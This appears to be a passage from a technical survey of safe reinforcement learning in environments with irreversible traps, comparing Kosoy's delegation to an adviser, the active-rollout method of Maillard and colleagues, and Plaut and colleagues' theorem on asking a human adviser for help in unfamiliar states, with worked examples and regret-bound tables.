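The most demanding assumption is that the adviser never makes a fatal mistake. Suppose the adviser in the two-state example takes the ruinous action one time in 1,000, and the agent's hypotheses reflect this. He might then take either a or b under either hypothesis, so both actions pass the check. The agent never delegates and follows the hypothesis it drew, which is wrong half the time. Its average regret is again γ/2, the same as without an adviser.

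Under a more practical check, an action would count as safe only if the adviser takes it with more than some minimum probability. That would restore delegation in this example, but each delegation would carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruin, and Kosoy's theorem does not cover such an adviser.

Both conditions on the adviser must hold in every state, including states he has never seen. A pilot who always flies cautiously might be sane in level flight but not know how to recover from a spin, and the agent could delegate to him during one. Kosoy has acknowledged that the requirement is unrealistic for humans. She added that it makes the method unsuitable for modelling AI meant to prevent catastrophes, because the adviser would already have to be able to avoid all of them. An earlier version of her theorem relaxes the requirement slightly by allowing "corrupt" states, in which neither the adviser nor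 the reward signal is reliable.

### Small mistakes that add up

The theorem covers only finite MDPs. Kosoy believes it extends much further, at least to finite environments that the agent observes only partially, but she has constructed a counterexample showing that it does not extend to all environments.

The agent has three actions, a, b and c. The right action is a in environment A and b in environment B. The agent commits when it first takes c, at step τ, and receives no reward before then. For roughly the next τ steps, it receives a reward of 1 with a probability equal to the share of its earlier actions that were right. It receives nothing after step 2τ.

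The best policy is to repeat the right action and commit once half of the total discount weight has passed. This happens at about step 69 for γ = 0.99 and step 693 for γ = 0.999. The policy's normalised value, γ^τ − γ^(2τ), is 1/4 in both cases.

The adviser commits whenever committing is optimal and otherwise tosses a coin between a and b. Each wrong toss gives up about one step of reward, a minor short-term loss, so he looks sane by any standard that allows such losses. He also takes an optimal action at least half the time.

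But the agent learns nothing about the environment from the adviser's coin tosses, and there are no rewards yet to learn from. Until the earliest step at which committing could be optimal, the adviser behaves the same way in A and B. By then, the agent has taken its first 69 actions without knowing which were right.

Suppose the agent took a for all of its first 69 actions and then finds out whether it is in A or B. In A, it commits and gets 0.25. In B, it has to start taking b and can get at most about 0.094. The average is 0.172, and no other mixture of the first 69 actions does better. The average regret is therefore at least 0.078, nearly a third of the attainable value. The result is essentially the same at any longer horizon, so no algorithm can learn this pair of hypotheses.

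Neither environment is a finite MDP, because the state must include a count of past actions, which grows with the horizon. In a finite MDP, a safe mistake wastes a limited number of steps, however long the horizon is. In these two environments, the adviser can make about as many small mistakes as there are steps in the horizon, and the agent can identify them only when it is too late to correct them.

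One remedy would be to require an adviser who also avoids small losses that appear only much later. Kosoy thinks this may be too strict, since it could exclude most advisers. She hopes instead to extend the theory to hypotheses that describe the environment incompletely, for example as a game against an arbitrary opponent whose actions are restricted.

### Asking for rollouts instead of advice

According to Plaut and colleagues, only one earlier work besides Kosoy's uses outside help to obtain regret guarantees in multichain MDPs. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the learner can specify a policy and request a rollout, which is a record of the transitions that the policy produces, instead of exploring dangerous parts of the environment itself.

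In the two-state example, the learner could request a one-step rollout of "take a". If the rollout ends in state 1, a is harmless, and if it ends in state 2, the learner should take b. The learner needs only this one observed transition to decide, so nobody has to know beforehand which action is safe.

However, whatever carries out the policy may be ruined by it. The rollout could take place in a simulator or on a spare machine, as long as the substitute behaves like the real environment. Kosoy's adviser acts in the real environment and needs no copy, but he must already know how to avoid the traps. The task determines which kind of help is easier to get. An engineer might sacrifice a spare drone to test a manoeuvre, but a surgeon can only advise because there is no spare patient to test on.

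Maillard and colleagues prove that, in a large class of multichain MDPs, their algorithm has what they call active regret of order √T after T steps and requests only about log T rollout transitions. Kosoy's total regret, before normalisation, grows as the horizon to the power of 3/4. The following table compares the growth rates alone, with every constant set to 1, so the figures are not predictions:

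| Horizon | Kosoy: regret per step | Kosoy: delegations | Maillard and colleagues: regret per step | Maillard and colleagues: rollout transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 9 |
| 10⁸ | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0001 | 18 |
| 10¹² | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 28 |

The rollout algorithm has better rates, but the constants may matter more. Plaut and colleagues point out that the algorithm's regret bound contains a parameter, γ*, that depends on the environment. Two environments with the same number of states can therefore have very different guarantees at the same T. Kosoy's bound also depends on the environment, through κ.

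In grid-world experiments, Maillard and colleagues found that their algorithm did better than R-Max and UCRL. This is not a demanding comparison, since both are optimistic learners and optimism leads them into traps. Maillard's *List of publications* (2022) includes the work among those without published proceedings, so it had apparently not appeared in a journal or conference volume by then.

Both methods assume a finite number of states, so over a long enough run the agent could ask for help in every one. A machine in the real world may never be in exactly the same state twice, so it can use past advice only if it can tell which new situations are similar enough to old ones.

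## Asking for help in unfamiliar states

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proved that an agent with infinitely many possible states can avoid disaster while asking for advice on a share of steps that shrinks as the run gets longer. It left open whether the agent could also collect a high reward in an MDP with traps and no resets. In 2026, Plaut, Zhu, Russell and Juan Liévano-Karim published the final version of *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, which proves that an agent can do nearly as well as its adviser, provided the advice carries over between similar states.

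### Regret against the adviser

Plaut and colleagues describe each state by a list of n numbers, such as the position and speed of a car, and use the distance between two states to measure how similar they are. The agent acts for T steps in one continuous run. Before acting at any step, it can ask the adviser to show the action he would take in the current state. He follows a fixed policy, which need not be optimal. The agent knows a class of policies that includes his, but it knows nothing about the transitions and never observes a reward, so his answers are its only feedback.

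Let m(s) be the adviser's action in state s. Suppose the agent passes through states s₁, s₂, … and takes actions a₁, a₂, …, while the adviser on his own would pass through u₁, u₂, …. The regret is then

E[ Σ r(uₜ, m(uₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The two runs start from the same state and continue separately, so the regret includes the full effect of any permanent mistake. The aim is for both the regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than T.

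### When advice carries over

Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe on the current step if the agent takes action a in state s. Plaut and colleagues assume that, for some constant L and all states s and s′,

| μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′)) | ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

They call this local generalisation. The first term on the left is the result of taking the adviser's action for s in state s, and the second is the result of taking his action for s′ there instead. If the two states are similar, using the advice for s′ in s does little harm.

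For example, suppose L is 0.2 per millimetre, and a doctor has told the agent what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray. If the agent follows the same advice for a 3.1 mm spot, the chance of avoiding disaster falls by at most 0.02. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would fail when spots are compared by their size in millimetres. Plaut and colleagues reply that the two spots would not really be similar in that case, and that a better encoding would place them further apart.

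Whether the assumption holds also depends on how cautious the adviser is. Suppose a robot walks toward a cliff in one-metre steps, and falls if it steps forward from less than one metre away. An adviser who keeps walking until the last safe moment violates the assumption, because his advice for 1.01 metres is fatal at 0.99 metres. An adviser who stops three metres from the edge satisfies it with L = 0.5 per metre, since he never says "walk" within two metres of a place where walking is fatal. A more common assumption, Lipschitz continuity, requires the payoff of each action to change gradually from state to state. This fails at the cliff for both advisers. But if the adviser is optimal, Lipschitz continuity implies local generalisation, with a constant twice as large.

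Without local generalisation, even a simple adviser can be impossible to learn from safely. Suppose the state lands uniformly at random on a line divided into 100,000 equal sections at each step. The adviser takes one action in a single secret section and another action everywhere else, and any wrong action is fatal. An agent that asks 10,000 questions in a million steps can check at most a tenth of the sections, so there is at least a 90% chance that it never asks about the secret one, even though it will land there about ten times.

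### Why the adviser's policy must be learnable

Local generalisation limits the harm from each mistake but not the number of mistakes. Plaut and colleagues (2024) prove that an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

An example shows why. A line of length 1 is divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss fixes the right action in each. A wrong action has no chance of causing catastrophe at the edges of a section and a 0.00005 chance in the middle, the most that L = 1 allows. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess is very unlikely to cause catastrophe, but the agent makes hundreds of thousands of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run is about one in 80,000. The adviser is certain to avoid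 it.

The adviser's policy must therefore belong to a class that an agent can learn from a limited number of examples. For two actions, there are two standard measures of how hard a class is to learn:

- The VC dimension is the largest number of states on which the policies in the class produce every possible combination of actions.
- The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses each state in turn can force even the best deterministic learner to make.

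Suppose the adviser takes action A below some threshold on a line and action B above it. The VC dimension of this class of policies is 1, because no policy in it takes B at the lower of two points and A at the higher one. But if the threshold can be anywhere on the line, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, because the opponent can always pick a point in the middle of the interval where the threshold might still be and declare the learner's guess wrong.

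A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are sufficiently random. Plaut and colleagues require them to be σ-smooth, which means the probability that the next state falls in any given set is at most 1/σ times that set's probability under some fixed baseline distribution. With σ = 0.1, a set with a baseline probability of 1% has at most a 10% chance of containing the next state. This excludes many deterministic environments, because at most ten states could ever follow an action with certainty. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the smoothness condition is unnecessary.

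### From constant feedback to occasional questions

The proof uses three reductions, each turning an algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder one. It starts with a learner that predicts the adviser's action at every step and then always sees the correct answer. At this stage, only the number of wrong predictions matters.

Suppose the adviser's mark is at one of 1,024 known positions. The learner can predict by majority vote among the policies that still fit the adviser's answers. Whenever the majority is wrong, the learner rules out at least half of the remaining policies, so it makes at most ten mistakes however long it runs. The Littlestone dimension of this class is also ten.

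To need fewer answers, the agent asks at random with probability k/T on each step, so it asks k questions on average. It passes only those steps to the learner, which makes at most ten mistakes on them. Because these steps are a random sample, the expected number of mistakes over the whole run is at most 10T/k. With a million steps and about 32,000 questions, that is at most 316 mistakes. In general, if R is concave and the learner's regret with constant feedback is at most R(k) after k steps, its regret with random questions is at most (T/k)·R(k).

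### Asking when no similar state is on record

The 316 mistakes could still be fatal, so the agent also asks in unfamiliar states. At each step it does the following:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through its record of earlier unfamiliar states for the nearest one in which the adviser took that same action.
3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, or there is none, the agent asks the adviser, takes his action and adds the current state to the record.
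4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

Familiarity therefore depends on the proposed action as well as the state. If the agent is near a state where the adviser braked, but the learner proposes accelerating, the agent still asks unless the adviser has accelerated somewhere nearby. When the agent acts without asking, it takes an action that the adviser chose in a state within distance ε. By local generalisation, this lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most Lε. The total loss over the run is therefore at most Lε times the number of the learner's mistakes.

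Plaut and colleagues choose k and ε according to the length of the run. For states on a line, k is T^(3/4) and ε is T^(−1/2). With L = 1 and the 1,024 possible marks, the bounds are:

| Steps T | Random questions k | Learner's mistakes | Loss per mistake | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 32,000 | 316 | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| 10⁸ | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 10¹² | 1 billion | 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

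The number of mistakes grows, but the loss from each one shrinks faster. Questions in unfamiliar states add relatively little. If the line has length 1, then at T = 10⁶ it can hold at most 1,000 recorded states per action that are more than 0.001 apart. The agent may also ask again near an earlier question because the learner proposed the wrong action, but each such repeat counts as one of the 316 mistakes.

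The total loss can approach zero only because the agent knows T in advance and follows a more cautious rule for asking in longer runs. Plaut and colleagues write that restarting the algorithm with a doubled horizon, a standard trick, removes the need to know T. This works for ordinary regret but does not seem to work here, because an agent that doesn't know T takes some risk in its first, short phase and cannot reduce that risk later. Asking at every step for a long time at the start could keep the total loss below a chosen limit, but could not make it approach zero.

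Help can also make a class learnable that otherwise is not. When the mark can be anywhere on the line, an opponent can force endless wrong predictions, but those close to the mark cause almost no loss. The 2024 paper gives an algorithm that divides the line into short intervals, asks for help once in each interval it visits, and splits an interval in half after using it many times. For a line of length 1 with L = 1, a million steps and at most 158,000 questions, its total loss is at most 0.004, even if an opponent chooses every state.

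### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A self-driving car that never leaves the garage never crashes, but it doesn't take anyone anywhere. Plaut and colleagues nevertheless prove that the algorithm just described earns nearly as much reward as the adviser, without any change. They split the regret into two parts by adding and subtracting the reward that the adviser's actions would earn in the agent's states:

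- E[ Σ r(uₜ, m(uₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, m(sₜ)) ] is the loss from ending up in worse states than the adviser.
- E[ Σ r(sₜ, m(sₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] is the loss from acting worse than he would in the same states.

If the agent in Kosoy's example moves to state 2 while the adviser would stay in state 1, its whole regret of T−1 comes from being in a worse state, because it acts as well in state 2 as the adviser could.

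The loss from acting badly is easy to bound. In the example with 1,024 marks and a million steps, the agent departs from the adviser's action, on average, on at most 316 steps, and each departure reduces the immediate reward by at most 1.

Plaut and colleagues bound the loss from bad states by showing that the agent ends up in roughly the same states as the adviser. Let X be any set of states, such as those in which the car is on the motorway, and let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a leads from s into X. The algorithm's guarantee covers this μ as well as the chance of avoiding a crash, even though missing the motorway is not a disaster. Suppose the agent's total loss is at most R for every function of this kind, including those that use a different set at each step. Then at any step, the agent's probability of being in a given set is at most R lower than the adviser's. Because rewards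 lie between 0 and 1, this difference in states lowers the agent's expected reward by at most R per step, or TR over T steps.

This argument works only if the guarantee holds for every admissible danger function, meaning every μ that satisfies local generalisation. If the guarantee covered only crashes, a car that stayed in the garage would have no regret, and the agent has no information about which other states matter. The algorithm provides the broader guarantee because it never observes payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them. The bound would still hold if the worst admissible danger function were chosen after the agent finished its run.

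This requires a stronger form of local generalisation. When taken in state s, the actions m(s) and m(s′) must give any set of next states probabilities that differ by at most L‖s − s′‖. The cautious adviser at the cliff does not satisfy this condition. Walking and stopping are both safe near the three-metre mark, but they lead to different places, so the difference is 1 however close together the states on either side of the mark are.

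An encoding that places these states at least 1/L apart would solve the problem. But the agent's test for familiarity would then have to separate states where the adviser acts differently, and telling those states apart is much of what the agent is supposed to learn from him. So the assumption is considerably more demanding than it appears in the X-ray example.

### The final rates

For a class of VC dimension d and σ-smooth states, the final theorem gives these bounds:

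regret ≤ C · L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)

questions ≤ C · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ])

C stands for unspecified constants, and D is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits. If d is the Littlestone dimension instead, the theorem holds without smoothness and the 1/σ terms disappear. Only the transitions have to satisfy local generalisation, so rewards can vary abruptly between similar states. The theorem is for two actions. With more actions, the agent can run one copy of the learner per action to predict whether the adviser would take that action, and the total bound is the sum of the bounds for the copies.

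Both exponents are less than 1, so regret and questions per step go to zero, but the number of dimensions n largely determines how fast. The following table sets everything except the power of T to 1:

| Dimensions n | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Steps until the agent asks 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 10²⁴ |
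| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

With ten dimensions, the agent still asks on more than half of its first million steps, because the number of points needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. At intervals of 0.1, covering a line of length 1 takes ten points, while covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length takes ten billion. Plaut and colleagues call these bounds only barely sublinear when the number of dimensions, n, is large, and suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

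Traps do not seem to be the reason for this exponent, since Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012 for infinite MDPs in which every mistake is recoverable.

Plaut and colleagues suggest their result may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn a high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets. This claim depends on the environment being unbounded, because Kosoy's delegative learning and the rollout method of Maillard and colleagues already had guarantees for finite multichain MDPs.

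### What the guarantee requires

The agent is guaranteed only to match its adviser. If the adviser gets a reward of 0.5 per step where 1 is possible, an agent that also gets 0.5 has no regret, and because it never sees rewards, it can't discover the better policy. The guarantee is equally worthless if the adviser is likely to ruin himself. Plaut and colleagues argued in 2024 that it may be better to avoid applications that have no adviser who is almost always safe.

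He must also be available at every step and answer before the agent acts. This is more plausible for a doctor supervising an AI system that reads X-rays than for a passenger who has half a second to take the wheel.

To measure familiarity, the agent must know the distance from the current state to the nearest relevant state on record, but it doesn't need to know L or the encoding itself. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. If the detector wrongly classifies a new danger as familiar, the agent acts without asking, and the theorem no longer limits the harm.

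Computation is another obstacle. To handle a policy class of finite VC dimension, the paper's concrete algorithm works with a finite list of policies that approximates the class. For T steps and VC dimension d, the list has at most (41T)^d policies. With a million steps and a VC dimension of only 2, that bound is about 1.7 × 10¹⁵. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

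### Comparison with the finite-state methods

When the states are finite, the other methods need much less help. The following table compares growth rates, with every constant set to 1 and the horizon T standing for 1/(1−γ) in the case of delegation:

| | Delegation | Rollouts | Asking in unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | finite | finite | infinite, with a measure of distance |
| Form of help | a safe action, sometimes the best one | transitions under a policy the learner chooses | the adviser's own action |
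| Regret per step | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) |
| Requests | T^(1/4) | log T | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Requests at T = 10⁸ | 100 | 18 | 1 million if n = 1 |

For states on a line, asking in unfamiliar states has the same rate of regret as delegation but requires 10,000 times as many requests at this horizon. However, Plaut and colleagues (2024) note that the regret bound and the number of rollouts in Maillard and colleagues' method depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, so both become proportional to T in the worst case. Plaut and colleagues' own bounds cover every environment that satisfies their assumptions, even if an irreversible action loses all future reward.

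Kosoy's agent can outperform its adviser, but it has to observe rewards and plan with explicit hypotheses about the environment. Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't need these hypotheses, but it needs a class of policies that includes the adviser's. A designer may find it easier to describe how a good driver behaves than to list every way traffic might work. In other cases, such as a machine with a few possible faults, listing the hypotheses may be easier.

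Kosoy's theorem applies only if the adviser never makes a fatal mistake, whereas Plaut and colleagues' bound holds even if he does. If the adviser acting alone would have a 1% chance of ruin over the whole run, the agent's chance of ruin is at most 1% plus its total loss R. But if he has a fixed risk of ruin at every step, both he and the agent will almost certainly be ruined in a long enough run, and the agent's regret will still count as small.
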